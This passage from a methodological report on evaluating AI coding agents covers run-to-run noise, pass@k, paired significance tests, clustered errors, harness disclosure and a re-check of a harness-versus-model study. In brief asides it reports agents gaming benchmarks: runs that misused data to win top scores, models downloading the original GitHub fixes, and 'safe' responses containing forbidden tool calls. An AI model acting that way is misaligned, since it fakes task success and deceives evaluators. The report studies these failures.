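They treat a higher value as a sign of a more consistent agent, and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. But the correlation also depends on how much the tasks differ. An agent that solves every task 95% of the time is very dependable but has a correlation of 0. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.304 and GPT-5 had 0.629, which the paper describes as better consistency. The published variances imply that *w* was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09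 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more between attempts, mainly because GPT-4o failed almost everything. The correlation is useful for deciding whether to add tasks or runs, but a report should also give *w* or the standard deviation between runs.

### pass@k and pass^k

The same repeated runs show what happens when a system gets several attempts at each task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Suppose the evaluator made *m* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded. Writing C(*x*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *x*, the estimates for that task are:

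pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

The benchmark's result is the average over all tasks. For *k* = 1, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at a task, there are 120 ways to choose three of those attempts. Four of these contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 96.7%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%. Cubing the 60% success rate gives 21.6% instead. On average, cubing overestimates pass^3, because a success count above its expected value raises the cube by more than a count equally far below lowers it.

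Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. The system solves more than half the tasks at least once in five attempts, but fewer than one in six in all five. Pass@1 alone doesn't determine the other two figures. If all tasks were equally hard, a pass@1 of 34.4% would give a pass@5 of about 88% and a pass^5 of only 0.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent is steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

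Which measure to use depends on what happens to the attempts:

- pass@1 fits a deployment where someone uses the first result as it is, such as an assistant that proposes one fix for each bug report.
- pass@k fits a deployment that can retry and recognise a correct result, for example with a complete set of tests or a proof checker. If the check lets wrong answers through, real performance will be lower. pass@k also fits some safety tests, because an attacker may need only one success in many attempts.
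- pass^k fits a system that must handle the same request correctly every time without supervision, such as an agent that issues refunds.

Two systems can rank differently on these measures, so the evaluator should choose one, along with the value of *k*, before the runs start.

### Noise from the grader

SWE-bench grades code by running tests, which usually give the same result for the same code. Other benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and its verdict on the same work can change. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran the same agent 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which tests how well agents use large collections of tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. For each task in each run, the grading model writes a new list of criteria before judging the attempt against it, so the same work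 can pass in one run and fail in another.

The 18.9-point range includes changes in the agent's own work, and the experiment can't separate these from grader noise. An evaluator can measure grader noise by saving the attempts from one run and grading them several times. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did this three times for two models and found standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Complete reruns of two similar configurations had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. The second pair suggests that three repeats are too few for a precise estimate, because grading alone seemed to vary more (0.79) than the agent and grader together (0.70). Still, grader noise there was clearly far smaller than the spread on LiveMCPBench.

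More runs average out random variation in a grader's verdicts but not its consistent mistakes. When experts reviewed 95 LiveMCPBench attempts, they disagreed with 29 of the official verdicts. An evaluator can remove some of the noise by writing the grading criteria once and using them in every run, but should also check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

### Why the best run is not the score

Publishing the best of several runs inflates a score, just as picking the luckiest of ten equally good prompts does. Suppose each run of a system scores either 60.5% or 63.5% with equal probability, so its average pass rate is 62%. The best of three runs is 60.5% only if all three are low, which happens 1/8 of the time. The best run therefore scores 63.5 − 3 × 1/8, or about 63.1%, on average, which is 1.1 points too high.

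With scores that follow a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the inflation grows with the number of runs:

| Runs made | Average of the best run | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 63.3% | +1.3 |
| 5 | 63.7% | +1.7 |
| 10 | 64.3% | +2.3 |

If B's developer made ten runs and published the best, while A's made only one, most of a 3-point lead for B could come from picking the best run. For example, Devstral-2's best run in nano-agent at temperature 0 was 2.8 points above its average.

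Reporting only the best run also hides how reliable a system is. On an expense-report task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen scored only 0.10 in another run. This practice can also favour runs that broke the rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, 10 of 312 runs misused the data, including the seven with the highest scores.

Choosing the best of several attempts is legitimate if the deployed system will do the same and the choice doesn't use the data that produce the final score. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected the attempts that broke the rules, picked the best of three using one set of flights, and scored it on another. The chosen program was reliably better than one from a single attempt, but this result applies to a system that makes three attempts.

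## Compare two systems on the same tasks

Repeated runs show how much each system's score varies. If both systems attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can learn more from those runs with a paired comparison, which compares the systems task by task. This requires each system's result on every task, not just the headline scores of 62% and 65%.

### Why shared tasks reduce the noise

If a benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both A and B score higher, and the gap between them hardly changes. An evaluator who treats the two scores as independent counts this luck twice, as if A and B had sat different exams. The correct formula subtracts the part they share:

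variance of (B − A) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when B tends to solve the tasks that A solves. The independent calculation leaves this term out, so its interval is usually too wide.

Miller (2024) made this argument early on for language-model evaluations, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller also shows that pairing removes only the variation from task difficulty, which both systems share. If A fails a task through bad luck, B is no more likely to fail it, so the chance variation within each system remains.

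### One 3-point lead, two conclusions

If evaluators treat the two scores as independent, B's lead has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.65 × 0.35/500), or 3.04 points. The 95% interval is 3 ± 6.0 points, which ranges from a 3-point lead for A to a 9-point lead for B.

For the paired calculation, they score each task +1 if only B solved it, −1 if only A solved it, and 0 otherwise. Tasks that one system solves and the other doesn't are discordant. If *b* is the number that only B solved, *c* the number that only A solved and *N* the number of tasks, B's lead is (*b* − *c*)/*N*, with this standard error:

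SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*

B solved 15 more tasks than A, so *b* − *c* has to be 15. But the scores don't reveal the total number of discordant tasks, and the width of the interval depends on it:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both solved | 280 | 300 |
| Only B solved | 45 | 25 |
| Only A solved | 30 | 10 |
| Neither solved | 145 | 165 |
| B's lead | 3.0 ± 3.4 points | 3.0 ± 2.3 points |
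| p-value, McNemar's test | 0.105 | 0.017 |

The scores are 62% and 65% in both cases. With 75 discordant tasks, the interval for B's lead runs from −0.4 to +6.4 points, so the lead could be due to chance. With 35, it runs from +0.7 to +5.3 points, which is evidence that B is better. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, about 232 tasks would be discordant, and the paired formula would also give ±6.0 points.

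McNemar's test uses only the discordant tasks, which one system solves and the other fails. If the systems are equally good, each of these tasks is as likely to favour A as B, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With 75 discordant tasks, a split of 45 to 30 or more uneven has a probability of 10.5%. With 35, a split of 25 to 10 or more uneven has a probability of 1.7%.

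As a quick approximation, a lead is significant at the 5% level if it is more than about twice the square root of the number of discordant tasks. That threshold is 17 tasks in the first case and 12 in the second, so a lead of 15 is significant only in the second. A lead of fewer than six tasks, or 1.2 points on this benchmark, can never pass the exact test, even if B solved everything A solved.

Both cases are probably optimistic for a single run of each system. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models with similar scores on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The variance of the difference on a task was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one model's pass rate. At a pass rate of 62%, that implies about 118 discordant tasks and an interval of about ±4.3 points, so the interval around a 3-point lead would normally include zero.

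Two systems can have many discordant tasks without having different strengths. In the earlier example of run-to-run noise, two runs of A had different outcomes on 112 tasks. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) gave models the same unaltered questions twice, and 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Their models answered questions and wrote short programs at temperature 0, without acting as agents.

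### Average within each task first

When each system attempts every task several times, the evaluator averages each system's results on a task before subtracting. If A solves a task in two of five runs and B solves it in four, the difference for that task is 0.4. Five runs of each system on 500 tasks produce 500 differences, and the standard error of B's average lead is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √500.

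The evaluator can also bootstrap by resampling tasks, as with tokens per solved task, keeping all of both systems' results on each task together. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many tasks, but it is useful for measures without a simple formula.

Miller also gives the variance of the lead after *R* runs of each system. If *w<sub>A</sub>* and *w<sub>B</sub>* are the run-to-run variances of the two systems on a single task, averaged over tasks, then:

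variance of the lead = (ω² + *w<sub>A</sub>*/*R* + *w<sub>B</sub>*/*R*) / *N*

Here ω² measures how much B's true advantage differs from one task to another. Extra runs don't reduce it.

Suppose that in one run of each system, B alone solves 67 tasks and A alone solves 52, about as many discordant tasks as Wang's rule predicts. The variance of the difference on a task is 119/500 − 0.03², or 0.237. If *w* is 0.112 for both systems, as in the earlier example, run-to-run noise accounts for 0.224 of this and ω² for only 0.013. The 95% intervals for a claim about tasks in general are then:

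| Runs of each system | Treated as independent | Paired by task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.0 points | ±4.3 points |
| 2 | ±5.2 | ±3.1 |
| 5 | ±4.7 | ±2.1 |
| 10 | ±4.5 | ±1.7 |
| Unlimited | ±4.3 | ±1.0 |

Five runs of each system would be enough to resolve a 3-point lead with pairing, but no number of runs would be enough without pairing. Wang reports a similar combined effect of pairing and averaging for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. Their difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero in a paired comparison of single results, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive stages of training. The model was still changing between those stages, so the five results aren't exact repeats.

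For a claim about only these 500 tasks, pairing doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the number of runs needed is the one calculated from the standard deviation between runs.

### Why attempts are not independent observations

Counting every attempt as a separate observation, which gave the wrong intervals for the LeetCode scores, can also make a lead look significant when it isn't. For an extreme example, suppose A and B each get exactly the same results every time they run, with the split of 45 to 30 from the first case. Four more runs add no new information, but pooling all five turns the split into 225 to 150. The interval shrinks from ±3.4 to ±1.5 points, and the p-value falls from 0.105 to about 0.0001.

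Real systems vary from run to run, so the error is usually smaller. Averaging within tasks avoids it.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) followed this procedure in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* They gave Claude Code and Codex CLI a single tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python and shell commands, and compared it with the cheaper of two ordinary sets of tools. Each agent attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench tasks three times with each set. The researchers averaged the three results for each task and then compared the averages, because they treated the task, not the individual run, as the unit of inference.

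| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | p | Change in cost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | 0.74 | −24.6% | < 0.001 |
| Computation | Codex CLI | +2.5 | 0.10 | −6.7% | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | −1.7 | 0.47 | +14.4% | 0.12 |
| SWE-bench | Codex CLI | +0.3 | 0.70 | −19.9% | < 0.001 |

The study found no clear change in pass rates, but large savings in two of the four combinations. Yang and colleagues report that several results were significant only with pairing. They also cite the cost of a Claude Code attempt on SWE-bench, whose standard deviation across tasks is about ten times the standard error of the paired difference. That comparison is weak evidence for pairing, because averaging over 100 tasks makes the standard error one tenth of the standard deviation even without pairing.

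The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the task differences by size, ignoring their signs, and checks whether the positive or the negative differences rank higher overall. A few extreme tasks therefore have little influence on the result. The test suits questions about typical tasks, but a buyer's bill depends on the average. For Claude Code on SWE-bench, average input tokens rose by 26.0% with a p-value of 0.75, probably because a few very long attempts account for much of the increase. A buyer would also want a bootstrap interval for the average.

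With only a few tasks, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small for a 95% confidence interval. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) compared two configurations on five tasks, and one led by 0.054 in a single run. One task favoured the leader by 0.300, which adds 0.060 to a five-task average, more than the whole lead. When Jarmak ran each configuration three times and averaged the runs within each task, the difference on that task disappeared and the overall lead fell to 0.0035.

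This smaller lead was 2.41 standard errors from zero. That would be significant in a large sample, but with five differences the threshold is 2.776, so it isn't, and the 95% interval, −0.0005 to +0.0074, includes zero. The threshold is higher here because the standard deviation is estimated from only five numbers. Fifteen attempts per configuration don't lower it, because there are still only five tasks.

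### When to resample by repository

Tasks can also depend on one another. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from only 12 repositories, and a model's strength in Django may improve its results on many Django tasks. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related tasks as one draw. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary standard error.

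Pairing cancels a repository's difficulty if it is the same for both systems, but not one system's special advantage there. To calculate the clustered standard error of B's lead, take each repository *r*, with *n<sub>r</sub>* tasks, and let *L<sub>r</sub>* be the number of tasks by which B leads there. If *m* is B's average lead per task, then:

clustered SE = √(Σ (*L<sub>r</sub>* − *n<sub>r</sub>m*)²) / *N*

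Suppose the 500 tasks came from ten repositories with 50 tasks each. B leads by 12 tasks in one repository, by 1 in each of three others, and by 0 in the remaining six, which averages 1.5 per repository. The standard error is √(10.5² + 3 × 0.5² + 6 × 1.5²)/500, or 2.2 points. With only ten repositories, the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the interval is ±5.0 points, compared with ±2.3 when every task counted separately. B's lead of 3 points is smaller than 5.0, so we can no longer conclude from the 25-to-10 split that B is better.

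Whether to use the clustered interval depends on the claim. B's evaluators should resample whole repositories if they want to claim that B fixes more bugs in other projects, and resample tasks within each repository if the claim is about other bugs in the same projects. Tasks generated from one template or built on the same dataset also form clusters. Resampling gives only a rough interval when there are few clusters, as with these 12 repositories of very uneven size.

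### How many close ranks survive

Evaluators have been slow to adopt these methods. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, so at most 16% ran a paired test. It also criticises unclear error bars. Anthropic, for example, labels some of its error bars "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without stating the confidence level. If that means resampling only the attempts at each task, the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

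Wang wrote in late 2025 that paired analysis was still not widely adopted, partly because it compares two models at a time, while a leaderboard lists many. The confidence interval for the difference between two models depends on how similar they are, so one error bar per model can't generally describe every comparison. Paired analysis also requires leaderboards to publish results for each task. SWE-bench does, so outsiders can do the analysis themselves.

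*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* used these results to compare the ten highest-scoring submissions on SWE-bench Verified, which form 45 pairs. It gave each of the 12 repositories equal weight and bootstrapped the differences. It counted a lead as stable if it was at least 2 points and its 95% interval excluded zero. Only 5 of the 45 pairs met this standard, 39 did not, and the result for the last pair depended on how the repositories were weighted.

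This count may differ from the number of ranks that a paired test on the ordinary scores would support. Equal weights give a few tasks from a small repository as much influence as many tasks from a large one, which widens the intervals. One submission's reweighted score of 76.8% has an interval from 69.0% to 83.3%. The 2-point rule also excludes some leads that may be real but small. Still, two of the top submissions scored 79.2% and 78.8%, and their order reversed under equal weights. Their scores differ by two tasks, a difference that can never be significant under McNemar's test.

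The study also limited each comparison to groups of tasks, such as a repository or a type of website, for which every compared system had results. On AgentRewardBench, this excluded the visual web tasks because Llama had not attempted them. Four of the six pairs of agents were then stable. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the study compared four systems on the three domains they shared, and a paired bootstrap over tasks resolved none of the six pairs.

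### Correct for many comparisons

If all ten systems in a top ten were equally good, testing the 45 pairs at the 5% level would produce 2.25 false positives on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 45 pairs would need a p-value below 0.0011 to count as significant. The 25-to-10 split, with a p-value of 0.017, would not be significant even if it were one of only four comparisons.

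Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction and can detect more real differences. For 45 comparisons, the evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The leaderboard study used simultaneous intervals instead. It took the largest error among all 45 differences in each bootstrap sample, then made the intervals wide enough to cover that error in 95% of the samples. All 45 intervals included zero, even those for the five pairs that had counted as stable.

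The right correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. Evaluators who chose to compare A and B before seeing any results need no correction, but if they picked B because it came first among ten systems, they have to allow for all the comparisons that could have produced a winner. The same applies to several measures in one study. Yang and colleagues report 16 p-values for pass rate, cost and two kinds of tokens. Six are below 0.05, and all six would also meet the stricter Bonferroni threshold of 0.003.

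### What pairing cannot correct

A paired test can show that one set of results is better than another, but not why. If B ran with a more generous memory limit than A, as in Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a paired test might show B doing better only because of the higher limit.

Both systems must also start each task in the same state. Jarmak abandoned a planned pairing because one side would have received a transformed copy of the repository and the other the original, so the agents would have had different work to do on tasks with the same names.

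Selecting tasks by outcome remains a problem too, and more pairs from such a selection would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

A flawed grader can leave the gap between two systems unchanged or create one. If a test rejects every solution, both systems fail and the task isn't discordant. But if a grader is more likely to accept B's style of answer, it creates discordant tasks that McNemar's test counts as wins for B. On AgentRewardBench, the success rate was 7.9 points higher under a GPT-4o-mini judge than under expert grading, and 8.6 points lower under a rule-based checker. Each ranked one of the six pairs of agents in the opposite order from the experts.

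### Test whether two systems are equally good

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two systems are equal. With the 45-to-30 split, the interval of −0.4 to +6.4 points is compatible with both no difference and a 6-point lead for B. To support a claim that the systems are equal, the evaluator has to rule out every difference large enough to matter.

To show that two systems perform about equally well, the evaluator chooses a margin before seeing the results, such as 2 points if a smaller difference wouldn't change which system a company buys. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One checks that the new system isn't worse by the margin or more, and the other checks that it isn't better by the margin or more. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in scores lies entirely between -2 and +2 points. The interval is 90% because each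 test leaves 5% on one side.

Suppose a cheaper version of A solves 308 tasks instead of 310, gaining 15 and losing 17. The difference is −0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.13 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side, from −2.3 to +1.5, so the two versions are equivalent within 3 points but not within 2. If the company only needs to know that the cheaper version isn't much worse, only the lower limit matters, and it rules out a loss of 3 points or more.

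The leaderboard study's 2-point rule requires a measured lead of at least 2 points and an interval that excludes zero. A system can pass even if its true lead is less than 2 points. In the 25-to-10 case, B passes with an interval from +0.7 to +5.3. Showing that B is better by more than 2 points would require the whole interval to lie above 2.

Yang and colleagues describe pass rates as "invariant" across their sets of tools, but they tested only for differences. For Claude Code on SWE-bench, the change was −1.7 points with a p-value of 0.47. Assuming a normal distribution, the 90% interval runs from about −5.5 to +2.1 points. These results don't rule out a loss of 5 points, though the tools may well make no difference.

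Showing that two systems are equivalent often takes more than one run of each. If they have equal scores on 500 tasks, there can be at most 36 tasks that only one of them solved to show equivalence within 2 points. With as much noise as in the 119-task example, each system would need at least four runs, even if their average scores were identical.

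## Report a comparison, and check a published one

Comparing A and B task by task requires data that most publications leave out.

### What evaluators report now

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The papers come from six leading conferences and go up to 2024, so the figure doesn't cover company announcements or more recent work.

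Reports on failed attempts are even rarer. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. None showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped attempts next to the headline score, and most dropped failures without any visible count. The rule for what counts as a success can also change the score substantially. When Masters and colleagues rescored saved outputs from MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another.

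Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which to cite. They rated how fully twelve benchmark papers disclosed their methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. The eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent benchmark papers reported what the evaluation cost. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so these averages are rough.

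### The harness card

Zhang and colleagues argue that agent comparisons are incomplete without the harness, and propose that every benchmark submission include a "harness card" with seven layers. The right-hand column describes the fullest harness in their experiment, based on their example card and the longer specification in the paper.

| Layer | What the card should disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
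| Execution | Where the agent runs, file and network access, limits on time and steps | SWE-bench's Docker containers; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | The tools, their schemas and the format of error messages | Only tools relevant to the task; short schemas; structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, compression, retrieval and memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries of older steps; a search that retrieves the five most relevant ones |
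| Scheduling | Stopping, retry and rollback rules | Three attempts with increasing waits; rollback by up to three checkpoints |
| Observability | Which logs and other records the evaluator keeps | Full logs; the last ten checkpoints |
| Verification | Checks on the model's output and the final solution | A self-check at every step; full output validation; detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions, possible side effects and human approval | A list of permitted tools |

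The example omits network access, which its own standard says the card should disclose, and the longer specification omits it too. Network access can matter more than any other setting. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the original fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

A harness card also doesn't describe the rest of the evaluation. A full report should add:

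- The exact model version, its settings and the dates of the runs, because a provider can change the model behind a name without notice.
- The benchmark and grader versions, the list of tasks, and a digest of the container image. A digest is a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents, so it changes if anyone changes the image.
- Every excluded task or attempt, with the reason.
- The number of runs, the number of attempts at each task, and the rule for choosing runs if the score doesn't use all of them.
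- One row for each attempt, with the task, system, run, outcome, reason for stopping, tokens, cost and time.
- The logs.

A reader can check a claim with even a small part of this information. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares two harnesses for a Qwen model on 570 cases, with three attempts at each. If a case counts as solved when at least two attempts succeed, the model solved 75 cases only in Qwen Code and 59 only in the other harness. Qwen Code's lead of 16 cases is smaller than twice the square root of the 134 cases where the harnesses differed, which is about 23. By this quick version of McNemar's test, which isn't in the paper, the lead could easily be due to chance.

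### Cost, trade secrets and leaked tasks

Repeated runs take a lot of compute: the 60,000 attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected used 25.58 billion tokens. Disclosing settings and results takes far less, because the evaluator already has them. If the evaluator deletes the logs, others who want to study something else must run new attempts. Masters and colleagues reanalysed published logs from GAP, a study of tool safety, without running the agents again, and found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls.

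Trade secrets are a more serious objection. A company may have spent years on its prompts and tools, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have strong incentives to compete on their harnesses. But the card covers settings and rules, not source code. For the system prompt, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash, a fingerprint that shows whether two runs used the same prompt without revealing it. A company that keeps more than this secret can still support a claim about its product if it discloses the product's version and budgets. To claim that its model is better, it should also publish results from an open harness.

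Logs can contain test tasks and working solutions, which may end up in the training data of later models. This is a good reason to withhold the logs of a benchmark with private tasks, but a weak one for SWE-bench Verified, because its original fixes are already public. The evaluator of a private benchmark can still publish each task's result under a code number and let outside reviewers read the logs under an agreement. Masters and colleagues' format allows for this by recording what the evaluator withheld and why. Bean and colleagues also recommend keeping a set of unpublished tasks for later tests.

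None of these objections justifies withholding the number of runs, the exclusions or the results for each task.

### An experiment worth checking

Zhang and colleagues disclose enough about their experiment for others to check much of it. They use it to support the claim that when comparable leading models work on long tasks, the harness often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model. They call this the "Binding Constraint Thesis".

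The researchers built three harnesses and drew 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks at random within difficulty levels. The minimal harness appends every step to the history and has no retries or checks. The improved one summarises old steps, shows the model fewer tools and retries failed calls. The full one adds self-checks and rollback. The table gives the scores from both runs of each model in each harness, with the average in brackets.

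| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Variance across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52, 53 (52.5) | 57, 56 (56.5) | 66, 65 (65.5) | 29.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55, 55 (55.0) | 59, 58 (58.5) | 64, 63 (63.5) | 12.17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52, 52 (52.0) | 59, 59 (59.0) | 61, 60 (60.5) | 13.72 |
| Variance across models | 1.72 | 1.17 | 4.22 | |

Variance averages 18.48 squared percentage points across harnesses and 2.37 across models, so Zhang and colleagues report that harness variance is 7.8 times model variance. They also compared each pair of models under each pair of harnesses, and found that the leading model changed between the two harnesses in six of the nine comparisons.

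The scores, the variances and these two headline results come from the paper. The arithmetic in the following checks is this report's own, unless the text attributes it to a source.

### The gain from a fuller harness

Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's score by 13.0 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Whether chance could explain these gains depends on how much scores vary between runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, Devstral-2 had a similar pass rate, 63.5%, and a standard deviation of 1.1 points on 500 tasks. On 100 tasks, the standard deviation would be 1.1 × √5, or about 2.5 points, for one run and 1.7 points for the average of two. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so even the smaller gains are more than three standard errors from zero.

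The gain is therefore probably real on these tasks, but its size depends on the setup. Zhang and colleagues' logs show that attempts in the minimal harness often reached a plausible fix and then failed, sometimes because they ran out of steps. A limit above 50 steps might have narrowed the gap. The paper doesn't state which tasks the researchers used while developing the harnesses. If they used the same 100, the gain could be smaller on new tasks.

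### Why the 7.8 ratio is unstable

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were so close (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That choice suits a claim about comparable models, but it also keeps the model variance small, while the harnesses range from deliberately minimal to elaborate. Adding a fourth model that scored 10 points below the average of the others in every harness would have lowered the ratio of harness variance to model variance from 7.8 to about 0.9. With the original three models but without the minimal harness, the ratio would be 3.3.

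Chance alone could also produce a model variance of this size. If the three models were equally good and each average had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the expected variance between them would be two-thirds of 1.7², or about 2.0, compared with the observed 2.37. (The variance in the paper is calculated by dividing by three, the number of models, instead of two, hence the two-thirds.) With equally good models, 95% of repeated experiments would give a variance between about 0.4 and 4.9. Dividing the harness variance of 18.48 by these limits gives ratios from about 4 to 44.

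The ratio also depends on its definition. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that both averages include the interaction between model and harness. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the interaction contributes 1.81 to each. Without it, the variance is 16.67 for harnesses and 0.56 for models. Another formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper defines harness and model variance this way, and it would give a ratio of about 30 for the same table.

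### Six reversals out of a possible six

Six reversals out of nine is the maximum for three pairs of models compared across three harnesses, because each pair can produce at most two. A pair produces none if the same model leads in all three harnesses, and two if one model leads in two harnesses and the other leads in the third.

If the order of the models in each harness were random, each comparison would have an even chance of a reversal, and the average would be 4.5 reversals. There would be six reversals in 17 of 36 equally likely cases (47%). The count would also have dropped from six to four if GPT-5.4 had succeeded in just two more attempts in the improved harness, because it would have overtaken Kimi K2.6 there.

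The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the best model depends on the harness. GLM-5.1 gained 4.5 points more than the other two models, which is the clearest sign of an interaction, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero.

### Two runs that nearly agree

The two runs of each combination differ by at most one task, and in three of the nine their scores are identical. Other evidence on noise predicts larger differences. With Devstral-2's standard deviation, two runs on 100 tasks would be within one task of each other only about a third of the time. If the combinations are independent, all nine would be that close about once in 20,000 experiments. Even with the lowest standard deviation Bjarnason and colleagues measured for any configuration, 0.7 points, this would happen in about one in 500 experiments.

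Liu and Han's reruns of 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks support the same conclusion. Repeating a run without changes altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. If 13 of 100 tasks change, and each is equally likely to switch from pass to fail or from fail to pass, the difference between the two runs' scores has a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.6 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues call these "two final runs" and describe the results in their cost table as "selected final artifacts", but they don't explain how they chose them. The cause of the close agreement is unclear, and these systems may vary less between runs than those in the other studies. If so, most of the model variance of 2.37 is real and the ratio is less sensitive to chance than the calculation above suggests, though it still depends on the choice of models. The paper reports ratios of 8.72 and 6.76 for the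 separate runs as evidence that the pattern is stable, but two runs this similar should give similar ratios anyway.

Results for each task would help show whether the systems were steady between runs. If almost every task had the same outcome in both runs, they were. If many outcomes changed but the changes cancelled out, the noise is larger than it appears from the scores. A list of all the runs, with the rule for choosing the final ones, would show whether those were selected for their scores.

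### Which claims survive

The finding that the full harness beat the minimal one still holds. So does the narrower claim that switching among these three harnesses changed scores more than switching among these three close models. The 7.8 ratio isn't a general measure of how much harnesses matter, and the six reversals add little evidence.

Later studies show how much such ratios depend on which models are tested. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on medical tasks, with three runs of each combination. Harness variance was 0.18 to 0.64 times model variance across four kinds of task. When they kept only three of the models, the ratio for one kind of task rose to 1.45. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the range of model effects across benchmarks was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five harnesses. A harness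 typically moved a model's score by 1.4 to 4.7 points from its average, while scores across all configurations ranged from 15.1% to 65.3%.

These studies don't refute the thesis, because the thesis covers only comparable models and the studies didn't select for comparable models. Liu and Han's result more directly challenges the idea that harnesses usually matter a great deal. On the hard tasks, switching between production harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating a run. But they also found large effects for particular models, and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that model rankings changed with the harness across its 66 configurations.

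Zhang and colleagues' main recommendation, to disclose the harness, doesn't depend on the ratio, because a difference of 8.5 points between harnesses is enough to mislead anyone who attributes it to the model.

### How to check a published table

A reader who has only a table of scores can apply these checks in order:

1. Decide whether the claim is about models or complete systems. If the harnesses or budgets differ or are missing, read the scores as results for systems.
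2. Turn the percentages into numbers of tasks, and look for missing tasks or attempts. If the lead would disappear if the missing tasks went the other way, it isn't secure.
3. Find the number of runs, and whether the score is an average, the best run or a selection. If the publication doesn't give a number, assume one run.
4. Compare the lead with the noise. For *N* tasks and *R* runs of each system, run-to-run chance alone often produces leads of up to about 93/√(*NR*) points. This assumes the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, so the limit is lower for scores near 0% or 100%.
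5. Ask how the evaluator chose the models, harnesses and tasks. A choice based on earlier scores can make a difference look larger or smaller.
6. For a ratio or a count, work out the largest possible value and what chance alone would give.
7. Write down the strongest claim that passes all of these checks, and ask the evaluator for the results on each task if the decision needs more.

A and B each had one run on 500 tasks, so the limit in the fourth check is about 4.2 points, more than their 3-point gap.
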